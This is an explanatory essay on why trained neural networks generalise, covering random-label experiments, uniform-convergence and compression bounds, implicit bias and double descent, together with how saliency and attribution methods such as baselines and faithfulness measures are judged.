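# Explaining neural networks: why they generalise, and what saliency and attribution methods show

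## What there is to explain about a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers from examples, so nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up applying. Someone who has a trained network can run it on any input and inspect every number inside it, but may still be unable to say why its answers are right or what in the input they depend on. Learning theory tries to explain why networks do well on data they weren't trained on, while attribution research tries to identify which parts of an input led to a particular output.

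### From pixels to a class

Much of both literatures deals with classifiers, functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the subject to philosophers with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. The classifier receives each image as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels.

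The simplest classifier of this kind computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias, using separate weights for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a toy case with four-pixel images and three classes: cat, chicken and dog. If the logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the classifier chooses chicken.

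Such a classifier can only draw flat boundaries between classes. A deep network avoids this limit by placing layers of intermediate units between the pixels and the logits. Each unit computes its own weighted sum plus bias, then applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. For a given layout of layers, the values of the weights and biases determine how the network behaves.

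Training chooses those values using a loss, a number that measures how bad the current output is for one labelled example. For classifiers, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the toy case, it is 0.37 if the image shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The gradient, calculated by calculus, gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. For the chicken image, the step pushes the chicken's logit up and the other two down. It pushes the cat's down about twice as hard as the dog's, because the network gave the cat a probability of 0.21 and the dog 0.10. The procedure doesn't refer to feathers or beaks, so training can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

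### The test set and the generalisation gap

People who train a classifier normally set aside some of their labelled examples before they begin. Gradient descent uses the rest, the training set, and the examples set aside, the test set, serve only to measure the finished classifier. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* chapter explains why with two students who prepare for an exam from past papers. One memorises every answer. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets about 90 per cent right on both old and new questions. The memoriser does better if the examiners reuse an old paper, but she may be unable to answer a new one. Measuring a classifier on its training set is like reusing an old paper. The training examples shaped the classifier, so its error on them tends to be lower than its error on new examples. The classifier is already fixed when it meets the test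 set, so its average error there is an unbiased estimate of its error on new examples.

The generalisation gap is the error on new data from the same source minus the error on the training data. A classifier that gets 1 per cent of its training images wrong and 6 per cent of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. A classifier with a small gap can still be bad, since one that gets 40 per cent of both sets wrong has no gap. If the training error is zero, the gap equals the error on new data.

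Many deep networks are over-parameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than training examples, and many of those reach interpolation, an exact fit to every training example. Networks of this size can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a perfect training score is not evidence that a network has learned a real pattern. Dive into Deep Learning points out that it is not evidence against one either. Nearly all the evidence must therefore come from the test score.

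The phrase "from the same source" implies what statisticians call the i.i.d. assumption, that every example, in training and afterwards, is an independent draw from the same distribution. Shuffling a collection and splitting it at random makes this assumption reasonable for the two halves, but not for pictures that someone takes next year with another camera. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial assumption about the "uniformity of nature", but add that it is not at stake in what the literature calls the generalisation puzzle. That seems right. The puzzle is why networks that fit their training data perfectly also do well on new data, and it arises even if the i.i.d. assumption holds. A complete solution would still leave open what happens when the assumption fails.

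### Three questions inside "why does it work?"

An invented case shows that the everyday question combines several different questions. A fruit growers' cooperative wants to detect a leaf disease from photographs. It gathers 2,000 pictures, half of healthy leaves and half of diseased ones. One photographer took all the pictures of diseased leaves, and she prints a small mark in the lower left corner of every picture she takes. The cooperative shuffles the pictures, trains a network on 1,600 of them and tests it on the other 400. The network classifies all 400 correctly, but its output depends only on the mark. When growers send in pictures from their phones, which have no mark, the network classifies every leaf as healthy.

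Someone who asks why this network works may want to know any of the following:

- why training found a function that is right on pictures outside the training set;
- which inputs drove the output for one particular picture;
- whether the network would still be right under changed conditions.

The network did well on the test because the mark is a real regularity in the cooperative's collection, and the network generalises from it without error. The score was not due to chance or memorising. A theory of why training favours regularities over memorisation would explain this success just as well as it would explain the success of a network whose output depended on the leaf. For a single picture, the pixels in the corner drove the output. Of the three answers, a grower cares only about the third, which is that the network is useless under changed conditions.

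The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails when conditions change. The change from the cooperative's pictures to the growers' is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a network and the data it receives in use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

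In this example, several rules would have passed the original test. A classifier could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues arrange the possible rules as nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also work on an i.i.d. test set, and fewer still work on systematically different data. A random test set can expose a rule that merely memorises, but it cannot distinguish a rule based on shape from one based on location, because the two always agree in that data. The same pattern occurs outside the laboratory, in classifiers that go by the grass under a cow or by a hospital's metal token on an X-ray.

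Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends partly on where the network will be used. If every future picture came from the same photographers on the same assignments, the mark would go on predicting disease and the cooperative would never notice a problem. So even knowing exactly which inputs drove an output is not enough to tell whether the network will fail. Someone also has to know whether those inputs will keep predicting the right answer. Using the network can itself change this. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default, and starts to lend by footwear. Once applicants learn this, they can buy Oxfords without becoming any more likely to repay.

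### Giving each input a number

Attribution is the standard tool for investigating which inputs drove an output. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. This is a narrow kind of explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish it from interpretability, which they treat as a property of a whole model, and from causal effect, which is how a prediction would change under an outside intervention on a feature. On their account, most attribution methods measure causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and users rarely state those assumptions.

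A saliency map is an attribution, or a measure of sensitivity, drawn as an image over the input so that pixels with high scores appear bright. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) set out to rank the pixels of a given picture by their influence on the score of a given class. They started from a simple classifier with one weight per pixel, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters, and looked for an equivalent of those weights in a deep network. They used the logit as the class score rather than the probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

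Sensitivity and contribution are different, but a coloured map does not show which one it measures. A pixel's sensitivity is how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Its contribution is how much of the output is due to its current value, which has to be compared with another value it might have had. The baseline is the reference input used for this comparison, and it represents the absence of information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, include a baseline in their definition of attribution because, they argue, people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they propose an all-black image.

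Absence is hard to define, however. Sarpong and Commey also list the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image as common choices. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise the user to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The cooperative could reasonably compare its photograph with a black rectangle or with the same photograph without the mark, but these are different questions about the same output.

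The choice of baseline is only one source of disagreement. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, show nine popular methods producing markedly different maps for the same picture of a bird. Which map to believe depends on faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the network in fact uses, whether or not people find the explanation plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, insists on separating faithfulness from plausibility and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Suppose a saliency map for the leaf network highlighted the brown spots on the leaf. A plant pathologist would find it convincing, and the cooperative would release the network. A faithful map would highlight the empty-looking corner that the network actually uses,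 and the same pathologist might well mistake this for a software bug.

Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They take this to mean that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves choices open, which anyone applying a measure has to justify.

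### A function small enough to check by hand

With a real photograph nobody has the correct attribution to compare against, so when two methods disagree it is hard to know what has gone wrong. A function of two inputs removes some of the fog:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

A neural network with two inputs and a single ReLU unit can compute min(1, x1 + x2), which equals the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1 and stays at 1 from there on. The network computes this as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). The unit has weight −1 on each input and a bias of 1, and the output multiplies the unit's result by −1 and adds 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind to illustrate saturation, where an output has reached its maximum and no longer responds to small changes in the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues use a version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

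For the input (1, 0.5), the unit's sum is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is 1. At the baseline (0, 0), the unit gives 1 and the output is 0, so the output has risen by 1. How much of that increase did each input contribute?

Without the ceiling, the output would be the plain sum x1 + x2 = 1.5, and there would be no dispute that the first input contributed 1 and the second 0.5. With the ceiling, those two amounts add up to more than the rise to be explained. The first input alone would bring the output to 1. The second alone would bring it to 0.5, but it adds nothing when the first is already present. (Shrikumar and colleagues use the point (1, 1), where the inputs are interchangeable and equal shares seem natural. At (1, 0.5) the inputs are not interchangeable, so that reasoning doesn't apply.) If two methods give different numbers at this point, they must be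 using different definitions of "contributed", because f is fully known and neither method can have missed something hidden inside the network.

Someone responsible for a trained network can sensibly work in a fixed order. The first step is to explain why training produced a function that does well on new data, and what can be concluded from its test score. The second is to produce attributions for individual outputs, stating the baseline and other choices behind each one. The third is to test the attributions, since an unfaithful map can look as convincing as a faithful one. The last is to use them, for instance to discover that a mark in the corner of a photograph affects the output before the growers do.

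## Checking whether a capacity bound explains a good test score

The oldest explanation of a small generalisation gap is limited capacity, where capacity is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. If a class cannot fit arbitrary labels, a model from it that fits the training labels has probably picked up a real pattern. Learning theorists made this precise with generalisation bounds, theorems that put an upper limit on the gap.

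Trusting a test score does not require a capacity bound. Once a classifier's weights are fixed, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, applies to its test error. The chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test examples. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this means the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95 per cent confidence. A capacity bound is instead meant to explain why a function chosen for its fit to one set of images should also do well on others.

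### The classical account

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover the training error, because with enough candidate functions one of them will fit the training set by luck. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which requires the training error to be close to the true error for every function in the class at once, and therefore for whichever function training produces.

For a class of N functions the calculation is short. Each function has a chance of at most e^(−2nε²) of looking better than it is by more than ε, so the chance that any of them does is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

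gap ≤ sqrt((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

for all N functions together, with probability at least 1 − δ. A larger class weakens the guarantee and more data strengthens it.

A network's weights can take a continuum of values, so N is infinite and theorists use other measures of capacity. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of examples that its functions can label in every possible way, using two labels. Rademacher complexity also takes account of the actual training inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

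R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here H is the class, each function h outputs +1 or −1, and a fair coin sets each σᵢ to +1 or −1. The average inside the brackets is 1 if h matches every toss and 0 if it matches half of them. R(H) measures how closely the best function in the class matches the tosses, averaged over many rounds of tossing. If R(H) is near 0, every function in the class has a small gap. If it is 1, the class can fit any labels, and the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees no more than guessing would.

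### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a test much like this coin-tossing one on real networks, using corrupted versions of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In some runs they replaced each label, with probability p, with a random class, so at p = 1 the labels had no relation to the images. In others they kept the labels and corrupted the images by applying one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, applying a different shuffle to each image, or replacing the pixels with random noise of the same mean and variance. They used the same training settings as for the original data.

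The networks still fitted the training data. The results below compare training on the true labels with training on fully random ones. Regularisers are additions to training that are meant to discourage memorising. The ones used here are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and, for the first two networks, random cropping of the images.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
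|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With the regularisers off, all four networks also reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels. The Inception network, which slides small filters across the image, therefore fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly. It got 85.75 per cent of new images right after training on the true labels, but only 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, which is about chance for ten classes. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

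At every level of label corruption p, the network fitted the whole training set, wrong labels included, while its test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as p increased. At intermediate values of p, a single network could memorise the corrupted labels and still learn from the rest.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the random-label test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels, although they hadn't adjusted any settings for the task. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their CIFAR-10 inputs, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, contain 2,352 numbers, so about 102,000 weights would be enough to fit any labels on the training images. The small Inception network has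 sixteen times as many. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary gradient descent found weights that fit random labels.

### Which explanations this rules out

Low Rademacher complexity can't explain why the Inception network had a small gap on the true labels. The runs with true and random labels used the same class and the same images, so the complexity was the same in both. A bound based on that complexity holds for any labels, so it must be at least as large as the gap with random labels, which was about 90 points. The bound is just as large for the true labels, so although it is correct, it doesn't explain why the gap there was only about 14 points.

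The same reasoning rules out the VC dimension and plain weight counts as explanations. Weight counts also fail to explain the differences in the table, since the three-layer fully connected network has only slightly more weights than Inception but a generalisation gap more than three times as large. The reasoning also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained function. Uniform stability is a worst-case property of the training procedure, so it doesn't depend on whether the labels are meaningful.

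Regularisers do not explain most of the networks' success on test data, even though they could confine training to a small part of the class. The CIFAR-10 networks lost only a few points without them. On ImageNet, test accuracy fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent without regularisers, but guessing would get only 0.1 per cent. Data augmentation alone (training on altered copies of the images) brought accuracy back to 72.95 per cent. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorising. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 was one exception, as it failed to fit random labels with weight decay turned on.

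The argument does not rule out explanations based on quantities that can differ between the two runs, such as the size of the weights after training or the way the data and the training procedure interact. Zhang and colleagues themselves pointed to the choice that training makes among perfect fits, such as the fit with the smallest weights in a linear model. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a blog post written about ten years later, makes a narrower claim than its title, namely that the result defeats complexity measures that depend only on the class and on label-independent properties of training. One commenter objected that even this matters less than the title suggests, because newer theories, such as those of infinitely wide networks, explain generalisation in other ways and never relied on the VC dimension.

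### Measuring the network that training produced

Theorists responded with bounds that take their values from the trained weights. Two such measurements recur. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. The margin of an example is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so a large margin means that the classifier is right with room to spare. In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and separately Neyshabur and colleagues, derived bounds of roughly this form:

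gap ≤ C × (product of the spectral norms) × (distance of the weights from their starting values) / (margin × √n)

C depends on the depth and width of the network and on the size of the inputs, and the distance is relative to the size of each layer's weights. A network that needed large weights to memorise random labels would get a worse bound than one that found an easy pattern, a distinction the classical measures miss.

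Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each run when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the weights ended up further from their starting values as n increased. Together these more than cancelled the √n in the bounds' denominator, so the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, using sixteen times as much data cuts the error to about 30 per cent of its original value but makes the bound more than six times as large.

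A loose bound can still be useful if it rises and falls with the test error, but these bounds moved in the opposite direction. This result depends on the batch size. Nagarajan and Kolter updated the weights after every example, and they report that the bounds behave better with larger batches.

### A classifier that generalises without uniform convergence

For their second result, they constructed a linear classifier that generalises well, although no uniform convergence bound can prove that it does. The construction is simple enough to follow with a few numbers.

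Each input has two parts. The short part encodes the label as 2u for one class and −2u for the other, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The long part is random noise unrelated to the label, with far more than n coordinates and a squared length of about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. The weights on the short part become 2nu, and the weights on the long part become the sum of the training set's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1.

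The classifier's output multiplied by the correct label is positive when the answer is correct. The short part always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to this product. On a new example, the long part contributes almost nothing, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the total is about 4. On a training example, the long part contributes about 32, because the weights already contain that example's noise, and the total is about 36. Reversing the sign of that noise changes the total to about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier therefore gets nearly all new examples right but every reversed training example wrong.

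The noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as likely a sample as the original. Under uniform convergence, a theorist can set aside a small fraction δ of all possible training sets as unlucky, but they must be the same ones for every function. Each function that training can produce fails on its own reversed set, and these reversed sets are themselves the ordinary training sets, so the theorist can't set them all aside. The bound must then cover a function whose true error is nearly 0 but whose error on an ordinary sample is 100 per cent, which makes the bound nearly 1. Discarding every function that training never produces doesn't help, because the remaining functions all have this problem even though their true error is tiny.

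Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar failure in a trained ReLU network. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Its test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities around the training points. New examples rarely land in these irregularities, but they still count toward a uniform convergence bound.

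This remains a conjecture for image classifiers. The theorem concerns specially constructed problems, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation. The theorem also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far true error can be above or below training error. A bound that limited only how far true error can exceed training error would fall outside the theorem, but they argue that existing tools, including PAC-Bayes bounds, don't provide one.

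Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure and work around it. They introduce a surrogate, a second classifier that resembles the trained one but depends less closely on the training data. The trained classifier's gap is then the sum of three amounts:

- the difference in true error between the trained classifier and the surrogate;
- the surrogate's own gap;
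- the difference in training error between the surrogate and the trained classifier.

Uniform convergence only has to bound the surrogate's own gap. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier misclassifies a string only if flipping all its bits gives a training string. It has zero training error and a tiny true error, but uniform convergence fails for the same reason as before. The surrogate is built by discarding the first k bits of each training string and averaging over their possible values. For 1,000 strings of 100 bits, with k = 20, their theorem bounds the expected gap by about 0.014.

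The example shows that uniform convergence can contribute to an explanation even where it fails for the trained classifier, but only if someone finds a suitable surrogate. Negrea and colleagues had a fully specified problem in this case, and in their other main example, a linear regression, they built the surrogate by removing the random errors from the labels. They also warn that the method becomes circular at the extremes, because a surrogate that doesn't depend on the data at all has no gap to explain, while one that keeps everything the classifier learned from the data is just the original classifier.

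### Counting the bits in a network

The classical formula for N functions divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among them. Compression bounds start by instead giving each function h its own share, δ × P(h). The weights P(h) must sum to at most 1 and can't depend on the training data. The ln N in the bound then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so a function with a large weight gets a strong guarantee however many other functions the class contains.

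One natural way to set the shares is by length of description. If a coding scheme chosen in advance can specify h in K bits, its share can be 2^(−K), and the bound becomes

gap ≤ sqrt((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With δ = 0.05 and a network compressed to 10,000 bits, K ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.26, so the true error is at most 26 percentage points above the training error. The small Inception network, stored as 1.65 million uncompressed 32-bit numbers, takes about 52.8 million bits. The formula then gives 19, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. To limit the gap to 10 percentage points, the network would have to fit in roughly 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

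The same formula separates the two runs of the random-label experiment. Anyone who has the images and a network that fits their labels perfectly can recover those labels. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so for almost every random labelling, no coding scheme can make the network smaller than that. Putting 166,000 bits into the formula gives a bound of 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. True labels follow patterns, so a network that has learned those patterns may have a much shorter description.

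However, a rule with a short description can still be a shortcut. Suppose the cooperative's rule about the photographer's mark takes 200 bits, while a rule about the appearance of diseased leaves takes 2,000. With 1,600 training pictures, the formula allows a gap of 21 points for the mark and 66 for the leaves. The guarantee is stronger for the useless rule, and it is still valid because it covers only pictures from the same source.

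PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a range of them. They replace K ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, where P is a probability distribution over weights fixed before training and Q is a distribution describing the acceptable weights afterwards. If many weights can vary without raising the error, Q can be broad, and the divergence doesn't have to include the information needed to specify those weights exactly. The bound then applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q.

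### What the non-vacuous bounds cover

Both kinds of bound have produced real guarantees. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes two results. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed PAC-Bayes bounds that were non-vacuous for networks trained on MNIST and vacuous when the labels were noise. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues showed with at least 95 per cent confidence that a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing.

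Such bounds are harder to get for language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first ones for models that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so they treated whole documents as the examples. The usual loss has no upper limit, so they gave it one by mixing a little uniform guessing into each prediction. To give the model a short description, they restricted its training from the start, keeping the random initial weights and generating all changes to them from a much shorter list of numbers, which they then rounded and compressed.

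For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the best bound on the rate of wrong next-token predictions was 96.41 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent for guessing. The bound on the average number of bits needed to encode each token was 12.12, compared with 15.62 for guessing. These guarantees are weak, but they rule out the possibility that the model only memorised its training text. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on wrong predictions became vacuous.

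The restriction makes the model worse at predicting text. On held-out text the compressed model needed 10.53 bits per token, while an ordinary GPT-2 needed 4.35 but had a vacuous bound of 70.76. The compressed model also often wrote ungrammatical text. So the guarantee doesn't cover the model that people would want to use. This pattern is consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's earlier suggestion that bounds on modified networks may succeed because the modifications suppress the small irregularities that defeat uniform convergence.

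Lotfi and colleagues also found better bounds for larger models and took this as evidence that size does more than improve memorising, but the differences are slight. The bound in bits fell from 12.12 for the smallest model to between 11.95 and 12.10 for four larger ones, and two of those four had worse bounds on wrong predictions than the smallest. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) made a more substantial advance by counting single tokens as examples, which makes n far larger and gives non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion weights. According to Wilson, work by Finzi and colleagues in 2025 makes bounds of this kind consistent with scaling laws, the regular relations between a language model's loss, its size and the amount of training text.

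### Whether the bounds remove the mystery

Wilson, a co-author of the 2023 language-model bounds, concludes that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. In his view, a model class can be as large as one likes without overfitting if the procedure has what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that doesn't exclude complicated ones. He thinks it was a mistake to believe that a model avoids overfitting only if its class is small.

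Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits a line when the data lie on a line, but it has enough freedom to pass through every point when the data are pure noise. So a model that is not a neural network has the same two abilities that seemed strange in Zhang and colleagues' networks. Wilson also shows that a Gaussian process, an older statistical model, reproduces their experiment with partly corrupted labels: it fits every training label, and its test accuracy declines gradually as the corruption increases. Zhang and colleagues had written that no precise formal measure was known under which such enormous models are simple. Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure.

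Wilson is right that there is no paradox. A model that can fit noise need not overfit when the data contain a pattern, and familiar theorems can certify this in particular cases. But the polynomial's penalty was designed to favour simplicity, whereas gradient descent was not designed to favour short descriptions. A compression bound applies only after training has produced a network that compresses well. Wilson points to evidence that larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, but calls the reason an open question. Lotfi and colleagues also write that the mechanism is unclear.

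## Explaining why training settles on a solution that generalises

Compression bounds do not explain why training finds a network that generalises when many other weight settings fit the same data but do badly on new examples. Most current explanations start from implicit bias, a training procedure's tendency to find some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

### One example and two weights

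Suppose a linear model predicts w1x1 + w2x2, and its only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 5. Every pair of weights with w1 + 2w2 = 5 fits this example exactly, so the solutions form a line through (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). If the loss is ½(w1 + 2w2 − 5)², its gradient is the error, w1 + 2w2 − 5, multiplied by (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights.

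Training starts with the weights at (0, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, the number that multiplies the gradient at each step. The prediction is 0 and the error is −5, so the first step adds 0.5 × (1, 2) and the weights become (0.5, 1). The prediction is now 2.5, and the next step takes the weights to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2). They can't reach (5, 0), because every step adds a multiple of (1, 2) and (5, 0) isn't one.

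The point (1, 2) is also the solution with the smallest norm, or length. Any other solution has the form (1, 2) + c(2, −1), and since the two vectors are perpendicular, its squared length is 5 + 5c². For (5, 0), c is 2 and the squared length is 25.

The same reasoning works for any number of examples. The gradient of the squared loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of those inputs, the set of all such sums. Any two perfect fits differ by a vector perpendicular to every training input, so the span contains only one of them, and by Pythagoras' theorem it is the shortest.

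The solutions can give different predictions for new inputs. For (2, −1), the weights (1, 2) predict 0 and the weights (5, 0) predict 10, while for (2, 4) both predict 10. The training data determine predictions only for inputs along the same direction as the data. For inputs perpendicular to that direction, the weights found by gradient descent from zero predict 0. Whether that is correct depends on how the targets are generated. The result also depends on the starting point, because gradient descent from (4, −2) ends at (5, 0).

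### Classifiers and the widest margin

The logarithmic loss used for classifiers has no lowest point. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction matters for the predicted class. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where that direction ends up for two classes that a linear classifier can separate. Multiply each input xₙ by its label, +1 or −1, so that a positive score is a correct one. After t steps the weights are

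w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ · xₙ ≥ 1 for every training example, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible.

Training settles on the maximum-margin solution because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 1 and 3, the nearer one contributes about 7 times as much. When the weights have grown tenfold, the margins are 10 and 30, and the nearer one contributes about 485 million times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights, and the weights become a weighted sum of those examples, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution.

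Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. This may be why a classifier can keep improving long after its training error has reached zero. Soudry and colleagues show that it can improve even while its loss on held-out data rises. They stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias.

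The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) completes the argument for linear classifiers: gradient descent finds a large margin, and standard margin bounds guarantee that a classifier with a large margin generalises. The argument is weaker for deep networks. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how the field should do research, Lyu and Li extended the large-margin result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. They also observed that margins, relative to the size of the weights, were still growing on MNIST and CIFAR. But Nagarajan and Kolter found that the margin bounds for deep networks get worse with more data.

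### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error first falls as a model grows, because a larger model can capture more of the real patterns, and then rises, because the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training set. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) found that test error fell again when models grew past the point where they fit every training example.

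Their clearest case is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training sets only the weights on N random features. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits and, when several sets of weights fitted equally well, chose the set with the smallest norm.

| Number of features | Training error | Test error | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below 10,000 | Above zero | Falls, then rises | Below its peak |
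| 10,000, the interpolation threshold | Reaches zero | Peaks, with no ability to classify | Largest |
| Well above 10,000 | Zero | Falls below the bottom of the U | Falling |

At the threshold, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the data, so the weights that fit it may be extreme. With more features, there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest norm can be much smoother. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten points on a plane. After adjusting for the number of features, the norm was about 695 for a fit with 40 random ReLU features and about 159 for one with 4,000, which looked smoother.

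Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a small network on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. By the same count, the peak for ImageNet would come at about a billion weights. Many ImageNet networks have fewer, and Belkin and colleagues conclude that the classical U-shaped curve describes those networks better. That count may be too high for classification, which only requires the correct class to have the highest logit. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 95 per cent of random ImageNet labels with far fewer than a billion weights.

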